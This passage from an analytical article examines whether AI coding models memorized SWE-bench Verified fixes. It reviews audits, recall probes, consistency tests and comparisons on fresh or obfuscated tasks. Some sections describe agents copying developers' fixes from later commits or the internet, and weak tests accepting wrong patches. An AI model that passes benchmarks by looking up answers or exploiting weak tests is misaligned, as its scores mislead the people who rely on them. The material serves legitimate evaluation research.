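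Short, conventional fixes have a high *p* because they involve few choices. GPT-5.2's hint already contained "username is None", so the main choice left was whether to check the password too. Suppose a model that had never seen the fix would add that check a quarter of the time. Once it had written `or password`, the remaining tokens would be almost certain. The chance of matching all 10 tokens would then be close to 1 in 4, or an average of 87% per token. Treating each token as a 50/50 choice would give 1 in 1,024 and greatly exaggerate the evidence.

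Gemini's diff has a similar problem. It changes two lines, but the second change repeats the first. A model with knowledge of the old file and the bug would need only the usual remedy, `\Z`, to produce both.

Programmers and models also often arrive at the same fix independently. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems (software that runs on several computers at once), compared 204 successful patches written by AI agents with the developers' own fixes. Of these, 160 shared at least one line with the developer's fix, and a program could fully analyze 155. In 38 of the 155, the agent made an edit that was logically equivalent but not identical to the developer's. *DDBench* also reviewed the closest matches manually and checked whether agents did better on older bugs or more popular projects. It found no strong evidence of memorization but could not rule it out.

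*PatchBench* (2026) treats a similar resemblance as a possible sign of contamination. In its example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex fixed a security flaw by adding the same safety check as the developer, in the same place and with the same return value, but with different error messages and an added comment. A word-for-word comparison would have missed this resemblance, so it can also miss a remembered fix that the model has reworded. But the *DDBench* results show why the resemblance doesn't prove that Codex remembered the fix, since there may be only a few sensible ways to write such a check.

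Matching wording is the strongest evidence of memorization when the writer had many equally good alternatives. The Astropy comment could have explained the code in many other ways, so chance is a poor explanation for Claude's reply, even though the reply is weak evidence about the fix.

Gemini is unlikely to have matched the pull request number to the bug by chance. Pull request numbers in Django's repository had passed 11,000 by the time of the username fix, so a random guess would be right about once in 11,000 tries. Nearly half of the benchmark's 500 tasks come from Django. With one random guess for each of those tasks, the chance of getting any right would be about 2%.

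That calculation assumes that the guesses vary. If Gemini tended to answer any Django identifier with the username bug, it would be right on this task and wrong on every other Django task, and a search for strong examples would find the one success. OpenAI could test this by publishing Gemini's replies to other Django identifiers. If Gemini named the username bug there too, its reply would still show that it had memorized the fix, but not that it associated the fix with this identifier.

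## Signs of recall while models solve the tasks

The conversations OpenAI published show that models can recite material related to the benchmark, but that material would barely have helped with those three tasks. To find out whether memory raises scores, researchers have to watch models solve tasks and look for solutions that contain information the task did not supply. They first need to know which tests require such information. OpenAI had engineers search part of the benchmark for these tests.

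### The audit of 138 tasks

OpenAI selected for review the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

The 2024 reviewers had approved all of these tasks. In the interview with Latent Space, Watkins said that a fault is much easier to find when a reviewer can see a capable agent's best attempt. She believed that the engineers in the new audit could compare the models' solutions with what the tests expected.

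They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand an unstated implementation detail | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check behavior the description never asked for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI's argument rests on tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though they seemed almost impossible. Some press reports wrongly say that OpenAI chose tasks that GPT-5.2 had failed, but that would have left out the tasks the model solved reliably.

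The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, where faults were most likely. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. If o3 remembered the name that a narrow test required, it could have passed that test every time, and the engineers would never have reviewed the task. The audit could therefore have missed some of the tasks on which memory helped most.

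### Why a narrow test works like a password

Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors, comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue behind `pylint-dev__pylint-4551`, a user asked for pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. For a variable declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

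The developer who made the change added a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description does not mention. The hidden tests import it from `pylint/pyreverse/utils.py`. If that file has no function with this name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any of the tests that depend on the import. A solver could make pyreverse draw exactly the requested diagram and still fail because it called its function `read_type_hint` or put it in another file.

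A solver that supplies the required name therefore either knew it from somewhere else or guessed it, so the evidence is stronger if the name is hard to guess. A model might arrive at `get_annotation` by following the style of the surrounding code, because Python programmers call type hints annotations and the same file contains a function called `get_visibility`. OpenAI accepts that some models might think of creating such a function.

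Passing wide tests is weaker evidence of memory, because a model can pass them by doing more than the description asks. OpenAI's example is `sympy__sympy-18199`, from a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The original pull request fixed three issues with a function called `nthroot_mod`, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. A model that fixed all three might have remembered the pull request, or it might have found the other two by checking the whole function carefully.

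### The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had identified as almost impossible. Each task is worth 0.2 percentage points of a model's score, so the 31 are worth 6.2 points. That total is not an estimate of how much memory contributed, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 without remembering anything, and memory may also have helped it on other tasks.

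Watkins's description of the tasks suggests that all 31 belong to the 82 with faults, although OpenAI does not say so. If they do, GPT-5.2 solved 38% of the faulty tasks. How surprising that is depends on how many attempts it had, which OpenAI also does not say. With one attempt per task, a model without any memory would need an average 38% chance of meeting the unstated requirements. But if GPT-5.2 had five attempts at each task and OpenAI counted any success, a chance of about 9% per attempt would be enough:

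1 − (1 − 0.09)⁵ ≈ 0.38

This assumes that every task is equally hard to guess and that the attempts are independent.

The o3 runs could help show whether such guessing is realistic. If o3 failed a task in all 64 runs, its chance of success per run was probably below 5%. However, the tasks that o3 "did not consistently solve" could include some that it passed in half its runs, and OpenAI did not publish the number of successes for each task. GPT-5.2 is also newer than o3 and may be better at guessing what a project's developers would have done.

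OpenAI does not say how many of the 31 tasks had narrow tests and how many had wide ones. It published a short excerpt of GPT-5.2's written reasoning for only one task, `django__django-14725`.

### What GPT-5.2 knew about `edit_only`

A model formset in Django is a group of forms on one web page for editing several database records. Graham (2016), in *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, pointed out that programmers had no reliable way to let users change existing records without also letting them add new ones. The eventual fix introduced a parameter called `edit_only`. In simplified form, a programmer would use it like this:

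```python
modelformset_factory(Author, fields=["name"], edit_only=True)
```

A different name would have worked just as well for users. Rav (2016), in a mailing-list thread with the same title, proposed an option called `can_create`, which a programmer would set to `False`. That name resembles two options Django already had, `can_order` and `can_delete`. But a test that passes `edit_only=True` would fail if the option were called `can_create`, because Python raises an error when a function receives a named parameter it does not accept.

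While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." It identified the code as a development version of Django 4.1 that might predate the parameter, and decided to add it. It also wrote that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

OpenAI describes this as knowledge of the release notes and says that GPT-5.2 correctly identified Django 4.1 as the version that introduced the parameter. The printed reasoning is less certain. It lists two possible versions and does not mention release notes. GPT-5.2 also did not need to remember the version, because the parameter was missing from a development copy of 4.1 and so could only have arrived in 4.1 or later.

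The better evidence is that GPT-5.2 treated `edit_only` as a parameter that already existed in a later version of Django. A programmer inventing a name would have no reason to wonder when Django had added it. GPT-5.2 appears to have remembered the parameter and then used it to solve the task. None of the conversations OpenAI published could show this.

### Whether it could have passed without remembering

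The issue text suggests that a model could pass this test without contamination, although Watkins told Latent Space that a test like it would be "pretty impossible to pass without this contamination knowledge". Graham wrote that model formsets had no way to create an "edit only" view, with those two words in quotation marks. Python programmers usually join the words of a name with an underscore, so a model could turn Graham's phrase into `edit_only` without having seen any later version of Django.

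At least one person probably took the name `edit_only` from Graham's description. Parth Patil took up the issue in 2019, about three years before Django 4.1 came out, and the blog post *GSoC Task 6* (2019) shows code in which a setting with that name stops the formset from creating new records. Django's developers did not merge that version, and another contributor reworked it in 2021.

A solver would still have to put the parameter in the right place. In Patil's early code, `edit_only` is a property of the formset itself. During the later review, the developers decided to make it an argument of `modelformset_factory()`, the function programmers call to create a formset. A capable model might choose this unaided, since it is a natural place for such an option, but the extra choice makes passing by luck less likely.

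Patil also used the name `edit_only` in a comment on Django's issue tracker in 2019, two years before the pull request that became the benchmark task. If a tester gave the model the tracker comments along with the issue, the model could read the name there. OpenAI says the model receives only the original issue text and the old code, so the comment should not explain GPT-5.2's success.

The model more likely learned the parameter from the release notes for Django 4.1, which it could have seen without training on the pull request, the hidden tests or any copy of SWE-bench Verified.

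This knowledge can still make the score misleading. The benchmark asks a model to add a feature that supposedly does not exist yet, but the release notes describe how the developers added it. When a company wants a new feature in its private code, the model has no such notes to remember. So it makes little difference here whether GPT-5.2 learned the name from the documentation or from the gold patch.

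The `edit_only` example is good evidence that GPT-5.2 remembered part of a fix while taking the test, but it does not show that the model would have failed otherwise. Similar reasoning for the Pylint task would be more convincing, because nothing in that task's description resembles `get_annotation`. OpenAI does not say whether the Pylint task was among the 31.

### The 83.6% ceiling

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible without outside knowledge, a model without such knowledge could solve at most the other 418:

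(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

When OpenAI made its announcement, the best published score was 80.9%, only 13 or 14 tasks below this limit. Latent Space asked Watkins what the real ceiling was, and she said it was hard to tell. Given the 31 tasks GPT-5.2 had solved, she thought models might already have reached the highest score possible without contamination.

Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, or about 470 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 tasks outside the faulty group, it must have passed more than 50 of the 82 faulty ones, so most of the faulty tasks can be passed in practice. The score alone cannot show whether the model remembered the unstated details, guessed them, or solved tasks that the engineers had judged too harshly.

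Some of the faulty tasks may be solvable. OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible", which the podcast's written introduction shortens to "unsolvable". Epoch AI has estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks contain errors, which would mean 25 to 50 faulty tasks instead of 82 and a maximum score of 90–95%. According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's original creators put the maximum at 87–95%. A score of 93.9% is above OpenAI's implied limit but within both ranges.

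SWE-bench Pro gives another reason not to treat the share of faulty tasks as a limit on scores. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, yet Ganhotra reports that the best score on the public part of the benchmark had already reached 80.3%. If every broken task were impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 70%. Both figures can be correct, because a task can also be broken if its tests accept wrong answers.

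Without OpenAI's labels for individual tasks, outsiders cannot tell whether newer models pass mainly the wide tests, which reward thorough work, or also the narrow tests that require hard-to-guess names.

### Claude Opus 4.6 solves nine tasks five times

A model that has memorized a solution might give more consistent answers than one that works the problem out. Song tested this idea in March 2026 by having Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each, with a new session for each attempt so that the model had no access to its earlier answers.

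The nine tasks were split into three groups of three. The first group was the three tasks in OpenAI's printed conversations. The second had suspected faults in their tests or test environment. The third was a control group with no known evidence of contamination or faulty tests, which models on public leaderboards solved less than half of the time.

Song gave the model the issue text without the repository and compared its answers in two ways. One measure was how closely they matched the gold patch, and the other was how closely the five answers matched each other. The contamination score combines them:

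score = 0.5 × match with gold patch + 0.3 × similarity among answers + 0.2 × (1 − spread)

The match with the gold patch is an average of BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. The similarity among answers also accounts for code structure and the number of edits needed to turn one answer into another. The spread is the standard deviation of the five matches with the gold patch. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination.

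For the username task, `django__django-11099`, the five answers were identical and their match with the gold patch was 0.911. The score is therefore 0.5 × 0.911 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.956. The results for all nine tasks are as follows, with the number of successful solutions taken from separate runs that included the project's tests:

| Task | Original group | Match with gold patch | Similarity among answers | Score | Solved |
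|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | Printed by OpenAI | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5 of 5 |
| django-11099 | Printed by OpenAI | 0.911 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 5 of 5 |
| astropy-7606 | Suspected fault | 0.283 | 0.998 | 0.641 | 0 of 5 |
| pytest-7571 | Control | 0.414 | 0.419 | 0.529 | 0 of 5 |
| astropy-13236 | Printed by OpenAI | 0.297 | 0.549 | 0.509 | 0 of 5 |
| xarray-3151 | Control | 0.394 | 0.286 | 0.457 | 0 of 5 |
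| django-10097 | Suspected fault | 0.354 | 0.301 | 0.429 | 0 of 5 |
| sklearn-14894 | Control | 0.211 | 0.408 | 0.406 | 0 of 5 |
| matplotlib-20488 | Suspected fault | 0.093 | 0.443 | 0.368 | 0 of 5 |

Song concludes that Claude Opus 4.6 recalled the solutions to the two Django tasks. It gave the same answer each time, wrote no analysis first, and took 4.5 to 5.5 seconds. On the six tasks with scores below 0.6, it began with an analysis and took 16.5 to 21.4 seconds.

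But the model did not need to have memorized either Django fix to produce it. For the login task, Song's prompt included Augustin's report, and copying the report's suggestion could produce five identical answers with the same two lines as the gold patch. The report did not give the file path, but a model could have learned it from older Django code without having seen the fix.

The username task can help distinguish copying from recall, because Grosse suggested `\A` but the merged fix kept `^`. If all five answers used `\A`, it probably came from the prompt, while five answers with `^` would be somewhat better evidence of memory. Song reports a similarity score of 0.911 but does not print the answers, so readers cannot tell which pattern they used.

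The comparison also doesn't separate memory from difficulty. The two Django tasks have very short fixes that their reports nearly state, while Song chose control tasks that models often fail. An easy task needs less analysis and has fewer reasonable solutions. Better controls would have been tasks created after the model's training cutoff, with equally easy fixes and equally helpful reports.

Answer length can explain some of the differences too. The two Django answers averaged 154 and 256 tokens, while those for the six low-scoring tasks averaged 1,084 to 1,424. Longer answers take more time to generate, so the response times add little independent evidence. Longer answers also have more places where two attempts can diverge. If each token had a 0.1% chance of differing, a second answer of 154 tokens would match the first about 86% of the time, and one of 1,156 tokens, the average for `astropy__astropy-13236`,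 would match about 31% of the time.

The formula gives consistency so much weight that five identical answers receive 0.5 even if they have nothing in common with the gold patch. This is how `astropy__astropy-7606` passed the threshold with a match of only 0.283. Song suggests that the model had memorized a different solution, possibly from an online discussion, but does not identify a source. None of the five patches for that task could be applied to the code in the separate runs.

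### The Astropy result and the reported separation

On the third task from OpenAI's conversations, `astropy__astropy-13236`, Claude Opus 4.6 by contrast wrote five different solutions, none of them close to the gold patch. In the runs with tests, all five attempts produced valid patches, but none passed. Song concludes that the earlier suspicion of contamination was a false positive for this model, and suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 was contaminated but Opus 4.6 was not.

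The two results are compatible even if both models remember the same things. Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted only the old code, not the developers' solution. Song does not explain why the later model's patches failed, but one would expect five varied failures from a model that knows the old code but does not remember the fix.

Song reports a "perfect separation" between contaminated tasks and tasks that the model reasoned through, with a *p* of about 0.012. The test counts how often a task from the supposedly clean group scores higher than one from the contaminated group, and this count, *U*, was zero.

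However, Song changed the groups after seeing the results, moving `astropy__astropy-13236` out of the contaminated group because it scored below 0.6 and `astropy__astropy-7606` in because it scored above. This makes the test circular, because putting the three highest of any nine different scores in one group and the other six in another gives *U* = 0 and the same *p*, even if the scores are random.

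The original groups compare the three tasks OpenAI printed with the other six. Two of those six scored higher than `astropy__astropy-13236`, so *U* is 2. Four of the 84 ways to choose three tasks from nine give a result at least this strong, so *p* is 4/84, or about 0.048. This is much weaker evidence, and the groups still differ in difficulty.

Song also reports that a simple rule distinguished recall from reasoning in all 45 attempts. Under this rule, an answer shows no reasoning if it starts with the patch and is shorter than 300 tokens. But Song puts `astropy__astropy-7606` in this category although its answers averaged 473 tokens, so the rule does not match the published labels. Song acknowledges that the rule needs testing on new tasks, and that results from nine tasks and one model may not apply more widely.

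### Answers in the issue or the test environment

The login task is part of a wider problem that researchers described long before OpenAI's announcement. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., 2024) examined the successful patches of GPT-4 working with SWE-agent, an early scaffold. On the original SWE-bench, the issue or its comments contained the solution in 82 of the 251 tasks GPT-4 solved (32.67%). On SWE-benchVerified, the same was true of 37 of the 112 it solved. These figures cover only solved tasks, so they do not show how many of Verified's 500 tasks contain an answer.

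Aleithan and colleagues also found that 25 of the 112 successful patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong or incomplete but passed because the tests were too weak. When they excluded both kinds of success, GPT-4's resolution rate fell from 22.4% to 10.0%. Both kinds can occur without the model remembering anything. But a model that copies a solution from the prompt can appear to have memorized it, because its patch will closely match the gold patch.

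An agent can also find the answer in its test environment. A report, SWE-bench issue 465, showed that some repository copies still contained changes made after the date of the task, so an agent that searched the project's full history could find the developers' fix and copy it. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed these later commits from the environments, and Song deleted them before the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6.

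Agents with internet access can look up fixes in the same way. Jain, of the coding-tool company Cursor, found in 2026 that most of one Claude model's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the fix rather than working it out. Someone who audits only the final patch could easily mistake this for memorization, because in both cases the patch contains details missing from the task description.

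OpenAI does not say whether it checked the 31 tasks for this kind of lookup. A lookup probably does not explain the `edit_only` example, because a model that had just read the later code would not need to write that Django "maybe" added the parameter. For the other 30 tasks, OpenAI has not published any reasoning or commands that would show where the answers came from.

Later commits and helpful bug reports can explain some successes on the benchmark, but not the replies that OpenAI published, because the models that gave those replies had no repository to search and didn't have the full issue text to copy.

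## Comparisons with tasks from outside the benchmark

A model that passes a task through skill should do about as well on similar tasks from elsewhere. A model that remembers the fix should lose its advantage on tasks it never saw in training. Researchers can therefore test a model on SWE-bench Verified and on other tasks and compare the scores. The trouble is that two sets of tasks usually differ in several ways at once:

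gap between scores = task memory + repository familiarity + difference in difficulty

Task memory is a model's memory of a particular fix or benchmark item, while repository familiarity would help it with any task in a project, even one nobody has posted yet. Comparing Verified with newer tasks from the same repositories keeps familiarity roughly equal, so a higher score on Verified suggests task memory. To measure familiarity, researchers can compare unseen tasks from the benchmark's 12 repositories with unseen tasks from other projects. Comparing Verified with tasks from other projects doesn't separate the two effects. Each comparison also requires the tasks to be equally hard.

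### Naming the faulty file from the bug report

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) makes several comparisons with tasks from outside the benchmark. It covers ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 4 Opus, all older than the three that OpenAI later probed.

In one experiment, models were given only the repository's name and the issue text, and had to name the file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch edits. On Verified, the models were right 60% to 76% of the time, and o3 was the most accurate.

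Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 200 tasks from the original SWE-bench that are not in Verified, 217 newer tasks from the same repositories, and 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. Some issues mention the path of the faulty file, so they also reported results for only those issues in which a simple search found no file path or import statement. Averaging the values in their charts over the ten models gives:

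| Tasks | All issues | Issues without a path |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer tasks, same repositories | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Tasks from other repositories | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The models found the right file much more often on SWE-bench Verified than on newer tasks from the same repositories. Copying paths from the issue doesn't explain this gap, because it grew slightly when issues containing a path were excluded.

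The article's text and charts give different figures for some of these results. For the newer tasks, the range is 50–68% in the text and 43–59% in the chart. The 68% can't be right, because the best model found the file in about 50% of the 160 newer issues without a path, and finding it in all 57 others would have brought its total to only 63%. For other repositories, the maximum is 53% in the text and 56% in the chart.

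The disagreement between the text and the chart affects the conclusion. Liang and colleagues argue that the models remember particular tasks and are also biased toward the 12 repositories in SWE-bench. If the text were right, models would do better on new tasks from those repositories than on tasks from other projects, which would support the claim of bias. In the chart, the averages are almost the same, so this experiment gives little evidence that models have an advantage on new tasks from the 12 repositories.

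### Other reasons for the gap

File names in a well-organized project are often predictable. One issue that Liang and colleagues quote concerns `RidgeClassifierCV`, a class in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and includes the line `from sklearn import linear_model`. A programmer who knows the library would look for a file about ridge regression in the `linear_model` folder. The search for import statements would exclude this issue but keep one that named only the class.

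A model's knowledge of a repository can also become outdated. If developers add or move files after the training cutoff, the model will do worse on new tasks even if it remembers no fixes. The comparison with newer tasks therefore doesn't fully separate memory of tasks from familiarity with the repository. It may also underestimate how much the models memorized. Liang and colleagues chose tasks mostly created after the original SWE-bench data, which dates from 2023, so some of the fixes could still have been in the models' training data.

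The small gap between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench is weak evidence of memorization. When OpenAI's reviewers built Verified, they removed vague issues, which make the faulty file harder to find. The mix of projects also differs. Django supplies 231 of Verified's 500 tasks (46%) but only 619 of the other 1,794 (35%) (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). If models found the right file 75% of the time in Django and 55% of the time elsewhere, the difference in mix alone would make their score on Verified more than two percentage points higher. Both sets have also been public since 2023, so a model could have trained on either.

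Differences in fame matter less in the comparison with other projects, because NumPy, pandas and PyTorch are at least as well known as most of the 12 repositories. But Liang and colleagues don't give the size of these codebases, and a model has more files to choose from in a larger one.

### What happens when the model gets a list of files

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) ran a similar test with Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. It compared Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, an older collection of bugs, and with two sets of newer tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly collects new tasks from GitHub. In half of the tests, the model also received the names of all the files in the repository.

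The models were reportedly about six times better on Verified than on BeetleBox at naming every file a fix changes from the issue alone. This task is easier on Verified. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that more than 80% of Verified's tasks require edits to only one file. By contrast, *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) accepts fixes that change up to 15 files. Claude 3.5 scores 65% on Verified and 12.2% on BeetleBox when it must name every file, but the gap narrows to 72.8% and 43% when one correct file is enough.

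The file list changes the result even more. These are Claude 3.5's scores for naming at least one correct file:

| Tasks | Issue only | Issue and file list |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34% | 74% |

On the January tasks, the list raised the score by 52 points and eliminated the gap. On Verified, it added only 11 points, apparently because Claude 3.5 could already produce many of the file names without it. Prathifkumar and colleagues take their results as a sign that the models had seen the benchmark's tasks. But a model that had learned the layout of Django and the other projects without learning any of the fixes would show much the same pattern.

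### Rewriting a removed function

Another experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closer to testing memory of the fix. They deleted every function that a gold patch changes, then asked eight of the ten models to write the missing functions in a single answer. The models were given the issue text, the rest of the file and the functions' names, but not the functions' parameters or documentation.

Liang and colleagues measured how much of the result matched the fixed code in sequences of five tokens, called 5-grams:

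overlap = matching 5-grams / all 5-grams in the model's answer × 100%

For example, suppose the original line is `if user is None: return False` and a model writes `if user is None: return None`. Counting each word and the colon as one token, the model's line has seven tokens and three 5-grams:

- `if user is None :` matches.
- `user is None : return` matches.
- `is None : return None` does not match.

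The overlap is 2/3, or 67%. If the model had written `if user == None: return False`, all three sequences would contain the wrong token and the overlap would be zero. A high score therefore requires long stretches of identical code.

Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap on Verified, at 34.9%. Its overlap was 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer tasks from the same repositories and 13.9% on tasks from other projects. The pattern was weaker for some OpenAI models. o3-mini had 3.6% on both Verified and the other SWE-bench tasks. o3-mini and GPT-4.1 also had more overlap on a set of C# tasks than on Verified, so the style of the code evidently affects the measure as well.

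Much of this overlap may come from code that the fix didn't change. A model that had memorized the old function could reproduce most of the new one, much as Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced old Astropy code from memory in OpenAI's probe.

For this reason, Liang and colleagues also subtracted the overlap with the old function from the overlap with the fixed one. On Verified, Claude 4 Opus's answers overlapped with the fixed code 6.2 percentage points more than with the old code. On the newer tasks, six of the eight models, including Claude 4 Opus, wrote code closer to the old version. This pattern would be expected if the models had trained on the fixes in Verified but only on the old code for many of the newer tasks. It is the study's best evidence that the models memorized the fixes themselves, but it is not conclusive, because the models could read the issue and could work out more of the repair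 when the bug was easier.

### Continuing the code before a fix

Liang and colleagues also used a version of the standard prefix test. They gave the same eight models the code before each passage that the gold patch changed, without the issue, and asked them to continue the code. They counted a task as memorized if the continuation matched at least one complete changed passage word for word.

The share of such tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% (158 tasks) for Claude 4 Opus. Skill alone probably doesn't explain the differences, because both versions of GPT-4o matched on about 18% of tasks even though o3-mini was better at finding the faulty file.

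Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified, so the results don't show how often a model would match a fix it had never seen. Many fixes change a single short line that a model could guess from the code above it, and tasks with several changed passages give it several chances. If a model had a 10% chance of guessing each passage, and the guesses were independent, it would match at least one of three passages 27% of the time. A match could also come from memorizing a later version of the file rather than the pull request or the benchmark.

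### The three probed models on fresh tasks

SWE-rebench has tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on complete tasks, so the comparison no longer relies on file names or missing functions. The Verified scores below come from Willison's list of results on SWE-bench's own leaderboard, where all three models ran with the same agent and instructions. The January scores are from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026), and the February scores are from the SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026).

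| Model | Verified | Fresh tasks, January 2026 | Fresh tasks, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 43.8% | Not scored |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | Not listed | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 51.7% | 64.4% |

All three models did worse on the fresh tasks, which came out after the models' release and so can't have been in their training data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33 points lower. The size of the drop is weak evidence of memorization, because the fresh tasks may simply be harder. Epoch AI describes Verified as mainly a test of simple bug fixes in a few well-known repositories. People also screened its tasks by hand, while SWE-rebench collects tasks automatically. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to detect unfair tests, and it agreed with human reviewers in only 67% of cases. The agents and some of the settings for how long a model reasons also differ.

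The scores also vary a lot from month to month. AI-Radar reports that GPT-5.2, at its medium reasoning setting, solved 51.0% of the 48 January tasks. A month later, at the same setting, it solved 64.4% of 57 tasks. A rough formula for the standard error, the typical error that comes from using a small sample of tasks, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the score and *n* the number of tasks. This gives about 7 points for January and 6 for February, so chance could explain much of the rise. SWE-rebench also changed its method in February. It removed a limit of 80 steps per task and, for some tasks, began to tell models the names of the functions that the tests call. The second change makes narrow tests easier to pass.

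Comparing models avoids some of these problems, because a harder set of tasks should lower every model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on Verified but about 8 points behind it on the January tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was 3 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on Verified and 12 behind it on the February tasks. Something specific to Verified, possibly memorization, may therefore have raised these two models' scores more than it raised GPT-5.2's.

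But the differences on fresh tasks are only about four tasks in January and seven in February. Rankings also change between months. Claude Opus 4.5 led SWE-rebench's October 2025 set, but in January it was behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model that it beats on Verified. And if memorization raised all three models' scores on Verified equally, comparing them would not reveal it.

### The same tasks in altered repositories

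Researchers can avoid searching for equally difficult tasks by keeping the tasks in Verified and changing how the repository looks. Chen and colleagues, whose recall test found signs of leakage on most tasks, reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. A program translated the agent's edits back into the original names, and the usual tests checked whether the fix worked.

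With all four changes, GPT-5.1 fell from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell from 56.7% to 42.3%, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop isn't comparable with the others.

Chen and colleagues tested each change separately on three models, and the results suggest that familiarity with the repository matters more here than memory of the issue text. Renaming had the largest effect on all three models and by itself lowered GPT-5.1's score by 7.4 points. Rewording the issue made no difference to either GPT model. Agents also spent most of their extra steps searching and reading. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch. Presumably the usual names had helped it navigate the code.

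New names could also make a task harder for a model with no memory of the project, because a name like "Query" indicates what a piece of code does and a replacement like "Ledger" may mislead. Chen and colleagues therefore made the same changes to 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 17.27% both before and after, which suggests that the changes don't make tasks much harder. This control is useful but small, since the model solved 19 tasks and a drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks.

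Li and colleagues made more disruptive changes. They routed imports through chains of intermediate files, placed slightly altered copies near the file that needed fixing, and moved constants into separate files. The average score of eight models on Verified's tasks fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from about 5 to 13. This drop is larger than the one Chen and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence of memorization because Li and colleagues designed the changes to require more reasoning across files and did not repeat them on fresh tasks.

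Scores can fall just as far when the repository and the task stay the same. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter tests to solutions from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 74.4% to 58.0% and GPT-5.2's from 71.8% to 56.8%. These losses came from patches that the original tests had wrongly accepted or that the new tests wrongly rejected. An exact copy of the human-written fix should pass any fair test, so the models probably did not reproduce that fix from memory on most of the tasks they lost.

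## How much of the score memory explains

A model that remembers a fix might have solved the task anyway, so proof of memorization does not show how much memory added to the score. Anthropic describes one such case from its SWE-bench runs in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). The model worked out, built and tested its own solution, and only then seemed to recall the gold patch, whose helper functions it reproduced exactly. Anyone comparing its final patch with the gold patch would rightly suspect memory, but the model's earlier solution might have passed too.

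### Score inflation

A benchmark score is inflated to the extent that exposure to the tasks raised it:

inflation = score obtained − score the same model would have had without exposure

The same subtraction works for a single task, using the model's chance of passing. Suppose a model would pass the username task 95% of the time without having seen the fix, and now always passes. At 0.2 points per task, memory adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 points to the total score. On the Pylint task, where the function name is unstated, memory might raise the chance from 10% to 90% and add 0.16 points. A model could therefore gain very little from remembering hundreds of fixes, but several points from remembering a few dozen hard-to-guess names.

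Nobody can observe the second score in the formula. To measure it for GPT-5.2, OpenAI would have to find every copy of the 500 fixes in the training data, remove them, and train the model again. It would also have to decide what counts as a copy. If OpenAI removed all later Django code and Django's release notes, which are the likely source of `edit_only`, the new model would also know less about Django in general, and that would lower its score too.

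### Experiments that measure inflation directly

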